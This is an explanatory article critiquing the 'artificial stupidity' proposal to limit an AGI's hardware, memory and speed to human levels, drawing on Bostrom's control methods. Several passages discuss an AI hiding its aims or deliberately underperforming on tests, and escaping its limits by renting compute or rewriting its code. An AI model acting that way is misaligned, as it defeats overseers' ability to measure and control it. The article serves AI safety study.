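# Artificial Stupidity: Limiting an AGI's Hardware, Memory and Speed to Human Levels

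## The proposal and the argument behind it

In AI safety, artificial stupidity means deliberately limiting an AI system so that it performs a task no better than a human does. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed it in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. Michaël Trazzi was then at Sorbonne Université in Paris, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They would give an AGI roughly a person's memory, speed and computing power, along with some human failings, so that it cannot become far more capable than the people in charge of it.

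### Superintelligence and its forms

The limits serve to prevent a superintelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy take that word from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses it for an intellect that far outperforms people at mental work of nearly every kind. Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. An example would be a system with a good lawyer's judgment that gets through a year's cases in an afternoon.
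- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds which together far outperform any existing group or system across many fields. A million copies of one competent programmer, splitting a huge project between them, might qualify.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its ideas might lie as far beyond people as algebra lies beyond a chimpanzee.

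*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, compares these forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The summary also reports Bostrom's claim that each form suits different tasks but could eventually produce the others, which matters for any plan to block only one form. For instance, a slow machine with brilliant ideas about chip design could design a fast one.

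### What the phrase covers

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call an AI artificially stupid on a task when "limitations are deliberately introduced to match a human's ability to do the task". The definition applies task by task, so a program could be artificially stupid at arithmetic and unrestricted at chess. In 2018 they listed cuts to computing power and memory alongside artificial stupidity, as if these were separate measures. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a shorter restatement in the journal *Patterns*, uses the name for any deliberate limiting of this kind, including limits on hardware.

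Most earlier uses of the phrase "artificial stupidity" had nothing to do with safety, and the idea of a machine that errs on purpose is older than the phrase. Turing (1950) described the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Critics had objected that a few sums would expose the machine, because it would never get one wrong. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He also distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, where the output is false. A deliberately wrong sum is an error of conclusion, made by a machine that works perfectly and could have given the right answer. Such errors are enough to win the game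 but do nothing for safety, which requires that the machine really lack the excess ability.

Residua's *On Artificial Intelligence* (1982) used the phrase "artificial stupidity" as a jibe at robotics, on the ground that robot builders were after stupid and docile humans. The phrase then became attached to chatbots through the Loebner Prize, a contest based on a simplified Turing test and first held in Boston in November 1991. Shieber, who had served as a referee, reprinted exchanges in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) in which the winning program misspells "therefore" and garbles other words. Five of the ten judges ranked that program as human. Shieber credits its success to its declared topic, "whimsical conversation", which let nonsense pass for wit, and he does not say whether the errors were intentional. *The Economist* ran an article on the Turing test in 1992 under the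 title "Artificial Stupidity", and Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) is a long piece on Loebner and his prize.

Shieber's account shows why a contestant might want to look less able than it is. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them did so because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

This older meaning was still current when the safety proposal appeared. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, *Building safer AGI by introducing artificial stupidity*, one reader remembered the phrase as a name for chatbots' spelling mistakes, which were made to fit the layout of a keyboard. An author accepted this as an example, since the designers had replaced perfect typing with imperfect human typing. The author distinguished this from an AGI that makes such mistakes on its own to pass for human.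 The second case is deception, which the safety proposal is supposed to guard against.

People also use "artificial stupidity" to mean AI that is bad at its job, such as a driving system that fails to detect a lorry across the road. A safeguard cannot rely on this kind of failure, because nobody chose it or set how severe it would be, and the next version of the software may not have it.

### Stunting

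The proposal is a case of what Bostrom calls stunting, which means controlling an AI by limiting its faculties or its information. He discusses stunting as part of the control problem, the problem of how developers can make sure that a very capable AI does what they want. John Danaher, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), compares the problem to hiring someone to find you a house. You cannot see how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained, and the agent will not have to live in the house. Developers are in a similar position with their AI, which may also be more capable than they are. They cannot confirm that it will do what they want by watching how it behaves, because a system with bad aims has good reason to behave well while people are watching.

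Bostrom sorts the remaining options into two families. Motivation selection works on what the AI wants. Capability control works on what it can do, and *Superintelligence 13*, another summary from the same reading group, lists its main methods:

- Boxing cuts down the contact between the AI and the outside world.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own interests.
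- Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires are tests, carried out without the AI's knowledge, that lead to a shutdown if it crosses some boundary.

Danaher's examples of stunting are slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data. He also reports Bostrom's dilemma, that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. Restricting data may also fail because a system given only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the wider world from them, or work things out by reasoning alone.

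Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not use the word "stunting", but they make Bostrom's idea more specific by limiting the machine to what a human can do. This limit is attractive because human-level intelligence is plainly useful and people have long experience of living with it. It is less clear that the limit is low enough. According to a discussion question in *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom worried about finding a level at which the AI is useful but unable to improve itself out of its developers' control. Humans build AI systems, so a machine with human-level ability, or at least that of the better engineers, could presumably build them too.

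The 2018 plan also goes beyond stunting in two ways. Some of the human biases it would build in would shape the machine's values, which makes them a form of motivation selection. The plan would also let supervisors see which processes are running and how much computing power each task takes, and would keep logs that the machine cannot erase. This monitoring is close to a tripwire.

### The argument in five steps

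Neither paper numbers its premises, but the case for the proposal needs all of these:

1. An AGI without deliberate limits could become superintelligent.
2. People could lose control of a superintelligence.
3. Human ability has limits, and researchers can measure them.
4. Designers can hold a machine to those limits while it remains generally intelligent.
5. A machine within those limits is safer than one without them.

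In support of premise 1, Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI is not inherently bound by the limits of a brain. They also cite Go, where programs went from strong amateur to weak professional to superhuman play within months. Go is one game with fixed rules, so the example shows how briefly a program may stay at human level in a narrow task but is weak evidence about general intelligence. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a better reason. The brain evolved under pressures that do not apply to a machine, such as the food supply and the size of the birth canal, so there is no strong reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. Bostrom's list of digital advantages, as summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, includes much faster components, room for many more of them than a skull can hold, and software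 that its owners can edit and copy at will. These considerations are enough to support premise 1, which requires only that superintelligence be possible.

Premise 2 has drawn more dissent. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two sceptics. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to go on reprogramming any AI whose decisions they disliked, and noted that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Both replies assume that people will notice the trouble while they can still act on it. Bostrom doubts this because he expects a capable system with bad aims to hide them until its supervisors can no longer stop it. Kelly's evidence also comes from systems far weaker than the ones in dispute. The premise is only that control could be lost, and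 neither sceptic shows that this is impossible.

Premise 3 concerns people rather than machines, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy collect estimates of how much a brain stores, how many items a person can keep in mind at once, how quickly people react and how many operations a brain performs per second. They admit that nobody knows the precise limits of human cognition. They argue that specifying those limits completely is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, because a designer who knew which questions a person can answer in a given time, and the probable answers, could use that knowledge to build a machine that passes. They therefore recommend a separate ceiling for each faculty and don't claim to have a full model of a human mind.

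Bostrom's dilemma returns in premise 4. The authors suggest limiting operations per second, storage and working memory (the information the machine holds ready for immediate use), and adding artificial delays. A computer that stays within these limits is easy to build, but the authors concede that nobody has shown it could be an AGI.

Premise 5 depends on how tight the limits are, and the 2018 paper describes them in three ways. Its definition says the machine matches a human, and its recommendations say the machine should be no more capable than an average person. When the paper explains why this makes an AI safer, it claims only that the AI's abilities will not exceed human abilities "by several orders of magnitude". A machine fifty times better than any person would meet that standard. Even the strictest version only makes the machine safer than a superintelligence. People commit fraud,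 break into computer systems and start wars with ordinary human abilities, and a machine with the wrong aims could do the same within these limits.

### Why limits on hardware are not enough

The authors do not think a smaller computer would be enough. Limits on operations per second and working memory address speed superintelligence. A machine within those limits could still be a quality superintelligence, which thinks at a human pace but better than humans do.

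Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks that mattered to survival, and that nothing guarantees the brain performs those tasks with the fewest possible operations. A machine with better algorithms could therefore do more than a person while computing less. They conclude that counting operations is not enough, and that designers must also define the machine's algorithms and structure precisely enough to be sure it works no faster than humans.

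An AGI might also escape its hardware limits later by renting computing power online, altering its own physical structure or rewriting its own code. The proposal therefore includes limits on software: a ban on self-modification (a system changing its own code, parameters or hardware), a set of human cognitive biases, and the monitoring described above. It also calls for an architecture close to that of the human brain.

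This second argument changes how the first should be judged. In recommending hardware limits, the authors assume that software limits will keep the machine from becoming qualitatively superintelligent or acquiring more hardware. The safety of the whole design therefore depends on that assumption, which is much harder to check than the size of a disk. Hardware limits are also partly meant to prevent qualitative superintelligence. The authors want storage too small to hold an offline copy of Wikipedia, because they would count a machine with permanent access to all that knowledge as qualitatively superintelligent.

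Both papers define collective superintelligence but barely address it after that. Neither limits how many human-level machines may run at once or work together, and in the online discussion one author even suggests using several sub-human AGIs to help design safer ones. A handful of them would not be a superintelligence, but a large enough number of well-organised machines could meet Bostrom's definition even if each stayed within its limits.

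### What the authors concede, and the 2020 version

The 2018 paper ends with four limitations:

1. The proposal covers only the case in which emulating a human brain with neural networks is possible and is the first approach to AGI to succeed.
2. Preventing the machine from improving its own hardware or software may prove very difficult, and may even be incompatible with corrigibility, the readiness of a system to let people correct it.
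3. It may be impossible to build an AI that works under such heavy constraints and still shows general intelligence.
4. The approach does not generalise, because nobody can build a safe superintelligence from this design.

The proposal assumes that AGI will be built from neural networks that emulate the parts of the brain, which narrows it a good deal. This is one of three routes to AGI listed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The others are a scaled-down version of Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of universal intelligence and Goertzel's own OpenCog project, which maps human thought processes onto a large graph. The proposal leaves them out because human limits would be difficult to translate to a machine that computes very differently. If AGI is built another way, the proposed numerical limits lose much of their meaning.

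They do not explain the conflict with corrigibility. One possible cause of it is that code the machine cannot change, for example because its designers encrypted it, may also be harder for people to change. The third concession implies that premise 4 may be false.

The last one rules out using the limited machine as the first version of something more capable. In a reply in the online discussion, the author instead describes the method as containment for safety testing, a way to study an AGI in a closed environment while it is still manageable.

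None of these concessions appears in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 2020 restatement. It keeps the definition of superintelligence, the three forms, the hardware limits and the argument that hardware limits are insufficient. It leaves out the list of biases and the rest of the software section, including the ban on self-modification and the monitoring. The result is shorter and each claim is easier to defend, but the argument is incomplete because Trazzi and Yampolskiy still assume software limits that keep the machine from outgrowing its hardware and no longer describe any.

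In 2020, Trazzi and Yampolskiy added a request for data. They now argue that an AI needs a formal understanding of human limits to serve people well and deal with them safely, and that designers cannot impose those limits until someone has established what they are. Many tasks have no standardised measurements, and the measurements that do exist are not in a single repository. They ask data scientists to collect these measurements in a common format, so that an AI researcher could look up the human limit for a task.

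## Which human sets the ceiling, and how it would be measured

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend that an AGI be no more capable than an average person. "No better than a human" can also mean other things. If everyone in the world attempted some task and got a score, designers could set the machine's ceiling for that task at any of these levels:

- the average person's score, meaning either the mean or the median (the score that half of people exceed)
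- the best expert's score, the highest that any single person reaches
- the result that all humans together could produce, dividing up the work and taking as long as they need

An average-person ceiling would hold the machine to the median human score on every task. Most adults cannot read Icelandic, remove an appendix or write a compiler, so the median score on each of these tasks is about zero and the machine could do none of them. Nearly every person, by contrast, beats the median at something, usually their job. A best-expert ceiling would permit a machine that is at once a leading surgeon, cryptographer and trial lawyer, which no person has ever been. If the ceiling is all humans together, the machine could do alone what now takes a company or an army, and people might not be able to outmatch it even if they all cooperated.

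Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* defines two of these levels more formally. HumanBest is an imaginary function that takes a problem as text, returns an answer as text, and can do whatever any human mind can do. It pools individual abilities but leaves out what people could achieve as a team, so it amounts to the best-expert ceiling. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds.

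A ceiling can nearly double depending on which human sets it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA, specialists with doctorates get about 65% right in their own field, and experts from other fields get 34%. A machine limited to a typical specialist's level in each science could score 65% overall. A chemist, who specializes in only one of the three, would score about 44% if the sciences had equal weight.

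### Human-level AI and AGI

In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that announces a new AI and lets you try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI can't do these things because it is human-level and most people can't do them either.

The answer is 289,421, and many people could find it with a pencil and paper. A ceiling therefore has to specify which people count, which aids they may use and how long they have. For some tasks, a ceiling set by the best expert would hardly restrict the machine. Yampolskiy mentions, for example, that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi.

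He uses the story to separate human-level AI from AGI, which many writers treat as the same thing. He calls an agent fully general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can, which people cannot do. For example, narrow programs can already predict a person's age, or whether they smoke, from an image of the retina, which he says humans cannot learn to do. He concludes that human-level AI ≤ AGI = superintelligence, because a fully general machine could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. He considers an AGI restricted to human domains and capacity to be human-level AI.

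Under these definitions, "human-level AGI" is a contradiction, and an AGI subjected to artificial stupidity is no longer an AGI. The usual definition of AGI, which requires only that a machine do about as well as people, avoids this problem. Yampolskiy also says his definitions settle the debate over how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, but they leave open the similar question of how long it would take to get from human-level AI to his kind of AGI.

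His examples do raise a practical difficulty, because if no person can do a task, the average-person and best-expert ceilings for it are both zero. A designer who applied either ceiling strictly would have to remove an AGI's ability to infer people's smoking habits from their retinas, even though that ability is probably harmless and a doctor might want it.

### A ceiling on every task or on the average

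Designers must also decide whether the ceiling applies to the machine's score on each task or to its average across tasks. A ceiling on each task stops the machine from outscoring the human on any of them. If the ceiling applies only to the average, the machine can outscore the human on some tasks as long as it scores low enough on others. A machine with superhuman hacking skills could stay within this limit by doing badly at poetry and chess. Yampolskiy points out that a machine can be dangerous if it surpasses people in just a few strategic domains, so a ceiling on the average offers little safety.

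Averages are especially misleading for current AI systems because their abilities are so uneven. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, whom the machine must at least equal in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They divide human thought into ten abilities, adapt tests that psychologists use on people, and give each ability a tenth of the total. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

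| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57% would put it well under a ceiling on the average score, but it has full marks in two abilities. Each ability is marked out of ten, so the table can't show how far a model exceeds an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues built the scale to test whether a machine has reached human level, and they say separately that current AIs are far smarter than educated people on some specific tasks. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90% without being able to store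 new memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, notes that these models fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile. The same system can therefore fall short of AGI because of one weak ability and still break a ceiling that applies to every task because of one strong ability.

Models from 2026 are uneven too. CodeSOTA lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, well above the specialists. But Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make mistakes in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that test how a system handles novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the two models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game to identify how they fail. Strengths and weaknesses also change from one model to the next, so designers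 would have to redo any list of superhuman abilities for every new model. GPT-5, for example, gained six points in mathematics and seven in reasoning over GPT-4.

To hold a system like this to human level on every task, its designers would have to find each ability that exceeds the ceiling and reduce it to that level. On each task t, the resulting system would score the lower of s(t), the original system's score, and h(t), the chosen human's score. It would never beat the human, but it would still fall short wherever the original system did, so it would be below human level overall.

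Cutting one ability can also damage others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses. A model that cannot store new memories can still work on a large program if its context window, the text it can take in at once, holds all the code. Cutting that window to the size of human working memory also removes the model's substitute for long-term memory.

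### Whether the limits of human thought can be specified

Before designers can remove what exceeds human ability, they have to know where human ability ends. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that specifying this completely is "AI-hard". The term imitates a classification in computer science that ranks problems by whether a solution to one would also solve others. Yampolskiy defines the terms as follows:

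- An AI-problem is any problem that HumanBest can solve.
- An AI-problem is AI-complete if every other AI-problem converts into it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps in the conversion grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem converts into it in polynomial time. It is then at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, and perhaps no human can solve it.

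Yampolskiy first shows that an unrestricted Turing test is AI-complete. The test is an AI-problem because humans can pass it. Any other AI-problem has an input and a correct output that people can write as text, so a judge can pose the input as a question and expect the correct output in reply. A machine that could pass every such test could therefore solve every AI-problem.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy then argue that fully specifying human limits is at least as hard as passing the Turing test. A program with the complete specification could pass the test by looking up the judge's question and giving one of the likely human answers after a suitable delay.

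If this is right, the problem is circular, because a safety measure has to be ready before the machine it restrains, but the full specification would come only with a machine that can already do whatever people can. The passage's heading, "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", goes further than the argument, since human-level ability is enough to pass the test.

The argument also uses two different standards of human ability. AI-problems include everything that any human can solve, but the proposed ceiling is the average person. An average person asked to derive a result in quantum physics would probably answer "I don't know". Given a specification of average human limits, a machine could give the same answer and pass an ordinary Turing test without solving the physics problem. The proof works only if the test compares the machine with HumanBest, and it then shows that specifying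 the limits of the best experts is AI-hard. Specifying the average person's limits may still be very hard, but this argument doesn't prove it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on "AI-complete", people have tried to formalise the term but mostly use it as a qualitative description of a problem's difficulty.

A ceiling doesn't need a full specification in any case. The conversion depends on knowing what people would probably say, and an upper bound gives far less information than that. For example, knowing that nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head in a second won't help a machine pass for human. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem in computer science, but the length of any route through all of them is an upper bound on the length of the shortest.

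Yampolskiy suggests finding such bounds by estimating how fast an average person works through a learning task, then checking whether they could finish it in 120 years, a generous lifespan. For instance, someone who read 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about 12.6 billion words in that time, so no person can learn anything that requires reading more. Right after the AI-hardness argument, Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that specific minima and maxima are still possible.

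A rough bound of 12.6 billion words is loose. Almost everyone reads far less, and a machine that had read and retained that many words would know vastly more than any real person. Tightening the bound requires measuring what people actually do.

### Data on human ability

In their 2020 restatement, Trazzi and Yampolskiy asked data scientists to collect such measurements in one shared repository. Psychology already has some of this material. The tests that Hendrycks and colleagues adapt are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities by how people's scores on many different tests correlate. These tests have population norms, which an average-person ceiling could use directly.

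They are less useful for finding the outer limits of human ability. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can perform. The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also omits some human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in an earlier version of the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and reports that the AGI definition excludes six of the sixteen as physical or sensory. A robot could therefore have superhuman manual dexterity and still score at a human level.

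*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes something closer to the shared repository. It divides cognition into ten faculties and suggests testing AI systems and people on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system's profile would show the percentage of the sample it outperforms in each faculty.

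Such percentiles would suit a safety ceiling. A designer could require a system to stay below the 50th percentile in every faculty, for example, and a supervisor could see which faculty exceeded that limit. The method works much less well for a best-expert ceiling, because a random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including anyone from the top one in a million. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

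Their paper is still mostly a plan. The profiles it shows are of hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They say earlier efforts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people. Six years after the call for data, researchers at a leading AI company were still proposing to collect much of it.

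Whoever collects the data will also have to record how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what their qualifications were and how the developers recruited them. It also asks for the statistical uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests. These details can change the measured ceiling, since people may try harder for a bonus than for a flat fee. Developers have not always followed such advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable differences.

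### When a low score shows a limit

A good human baseline doesn't help if the machine's score understates its ability. Although a high score on unfamiliar questions is evidence that a system has an ability, a low score may mean only that the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the work of getting a system's best performance "elicitation".

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with the harness's effect to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also warn that prompt quality can greatly affect how informative a result is, and that the same system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task. A supervisor who tests a model once, without tools, may therefore underestimate what it can do for someone who equips it better.

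The scores for GPT-5 need similar caution. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in "Auto" mode, in which the software chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning, so a setting that always reasoned at length might have done better on some tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that their definition leaves unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough to count. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI ability, identifies three ways published results can understate what AI can do: researchers may test an old model, a weaker model from the same family, or a good model in a poor configuration.

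When a test misses an ability, the error is worse for a safety ceiling than for a claim about AGI. A researcher asking whether AGI has arrived gets an overly cautious answer, but a supervisor checking whether a machine is still under its ceiling is falsely reassured and may give it more freedom.

The AI might also underperform on tests on purpose. Bostrom fears that an AI could hide bad aims from its supervisors, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that such an AI might hide its intelligence too. Its test scores could then look just like those of an AI successfully limited to human level. Hardware limits have an advantage here, because an engineer can check how much memory a computer has without relying on the AI's behaviour.

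## Human limits on storage, memory, speed and computation as limits for a machine

Trazzi and Yampolskiy base their limits for a machine on estimates of how much a human brain can store, hold in mind and compute. Those estimates are rough, and some differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Both papers contain mistakes, one of which is large enough to change whether a present-day model stays within the limit on computation.

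### Storage

Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate the brain's storage by counting synapses, the junctions where nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to one another. In 2018 they multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 5,000 synapses each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and assumed that each synapse stores one bit. In their 2020 restatement they start from 10¹⁴ synapses and get 10¹⁴ bits, but later in the article they give the total as at most 10¹⁵ bits. At eight bits to a byte, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits is 12.5 to 125 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes).

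One bit per synapse is a convenient assumption rather than a measured value. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that some synapses can encode several bits by varying the strength of their signals, which would raise the total, and that synapses are not completely independent, which would lower it.

Counting synapses gives an estimate of how much a brain might be able to store, which may be far more than it has learned. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, estimates the amount learned. He starts from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. He guesses that its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would compress to about 100 gigabytes (GB), and that they hold a hundred times more about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on than any person knows. That leaves about 1 GB for the person. He thinks such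 knowledge takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 GB, or roughly 10¹¹ bits. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB, and he suspects that even this rate is too high.

If he is right, the brain has about a thousand synapses for every bit it has learned. Byrnes can partly explain why the number is so high. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each handle a tiny part of the field of view, and each has to learn separately how to detect an edge. Elsewhere in the brain, one fact may need many synapses because the brain uses it in many different calculations.

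In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate to at most 100 GB, or about 10¹² bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks the text of those books would take about 3 GB if stored efficiently, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now also accepts that a system may need far more capacity while it is learning than its knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many guesses about the world that turn out to be wrong.

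A designer who allowed a machine 10¹⁴ bits because a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses might therefore be giving it room for hundreds of times what a person knows. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of Byrnes's post, argued that packing the same knowledge into less space means more computation is needed to use it. Byrnes doubts that this explains the brain's extra synapses, because he estimates that GPT-3 needs both less storage and less computation than the brain for similar work. If Cannell is right, however, designers cannot choose a storage limit without also considering how much computation the machine may do.

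Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend giving the machine much less storage than a human brain has. They suggest 10⁷ bits and call anything above 10 GB unsafe because the machine could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy attribute the figure of 10⁷ bits to Turing, who they say thought it a practical capacity for passing his test. The passage they quote does not support this. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits (he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹), and then added that engineers could build a store of 10⁷ with the technology of 1950. Even his 10⁹ was for a modest goal, a machine that an average judge would fail to identify at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Trazzi and Yampolskiy treat passing the test as equivalent to AGI, but AGI requires much more.

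They also mix up bits and bytes. They write 10⁷ bits as "10Mb", which is correct if the b stands for bits, and equals 1.25 megabytes (MB, millions of bytes). But they give the compressed text of English Wikipedia as "12Gb", where the b has to stand for bytes. If both units are read the same way, the unsafe level appears to be a thousand times the suggested one, when it is 8,000 times. The same confusion affects the 2018 paper's price of $50,000 for a brain's worth of disk space. At the paper's rate of $0.05 per gigabyte, 10¹⁵ bits would cost about $6,250.

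The Wikipedia argument has other problems. By the paper's figures, the text takes up 12 GB and would not fit on a 10 GB disk, which also has to hold the machine's program. People who carry Wikipedia on their phones also have permanent access to it, and they are not superintelligent. A machine could read and combine the articles much faster, but then the danger comes from its speed and reasoning as much as from its storage. The 2018 paper says such a machine would have direct access to "all human knowledge", which the 2020 version changes to the most complete encyclopaedia of human knowledge.

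The suggested 10⁷ bits of memory may be too little for any general intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider the objection that people see far more than that in a glance. They reply that coarse images are enough for a machine, since George W. Bush is recognisable in a picture of 75 by 50 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, that picture takes 30,000 bits, so 333 of them would fill the whole memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would add a separate visual unit to discard detail before an image reaches the AGI, but the AGI would still have to store what it knows about everything it sees.

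Byrnes has a hunch that even 16 MB, nearly thirteen times the suggested limit, could not hold enough knowledge for a machine to do what people do. He was responding to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982 that can address at most 16 MB. Yudkowsky's claim is about the best program possible, which people may not know how to write. Trazzi and Yampolskiy rely on a similar idea when they suggest an AGI could have an "elegant data structure" that stores information much more concisely than a brain does.

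### Working memory

For working memory, both papers use the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that a person can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Miller counted "chunks", units that the person already knows. Someone who has heard of the FBI can hold the letters F, B and I as one chunk instead of three. Later experimenters tried to stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and found a smaller capacity. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed this work in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and put the limit at about four chunks.

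To turn this into a design, Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrow a model that the computer scientist Manuel Blum developed to describe the calculations people can do in their heads, such as working out a password from a memorised rule. The model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with one tape for long-term memory and one for short-term memory. Writing to the long-term tape is slow, but reading from it is fast if the machine has the address of the data. Blum's tapes are infinitely long, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy would cap the long-term tape at the storage limit and restrict the short-term tape to two or three 64-bit pointers, each the address of a chunk on the long-term tape.

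"Artificial Stupidity" doesn't explain why it allows only two or three pointers after citing Miller's seven. That is fewer than even Cowan's four, so the machine might be worse than a person at following a long sentence.

In another way, the limit is too loose. A 64-bit address can distinguish about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ locations, while a tape of 10⁷ bits needs addresses of only 24 bits. Three 64-bit pointers take up 192 bits, and a machine that could use those bits freely could fit eight 24-bit addresses into them, one more than Miller's seven. Designers would have to limit the number of pointers as well as the number of bits. They would also have to limit the size of a chunk, since a single pointer could otherwise give the machine a whole textbook to work with.

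Trazzi and Yampolskiy want the machine to retrieve data from both tapes more slowly than a person retrieves memories. They give typical speeds for computers, about 10 GB per second for working memory and 100 MB per second for a hard disk, but no human figure for comparison. In 2018 they acknowledged that it is difficult to say how much information a brain retrieves per second. They omitted this acknowledgment from the 2020 version but kept the requirement.

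### Speed

"Artificial Stupidity" cites vision research that found the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. It proposes building a similar delay into the machine, with longer delays for larger or more complicated images.

A delay of this kind slows each image but doesn't limit how many the machine processes at once. A person who looks at images one after another, for 100 milliseconds each, gets through ten a second. A machine that spends 100 milliseconds on each image but processes a thousand in parallel gets through 10,000 a second. To hold the machine to a human pace, designers would also need to limit how many images it processes per second.

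For decisions, the 2018 paper suggests a delay modelled on Hick's law, which the psychologist William Hick published in 1952. The law relates the time a person takes to choose to the entropy of the options, a measure in bits of how uncertain the choice is:

T = a + bH, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here T is the time taken, pᵢ is the probability of option i, a is the time a response takes when there is nothing to decide, and b is the extra time for each bit. If there are n equally likely options, H is log₂ n. Hick's version uses log₂(n + 1) to include the person's uncertainty about whether any signal will appear.

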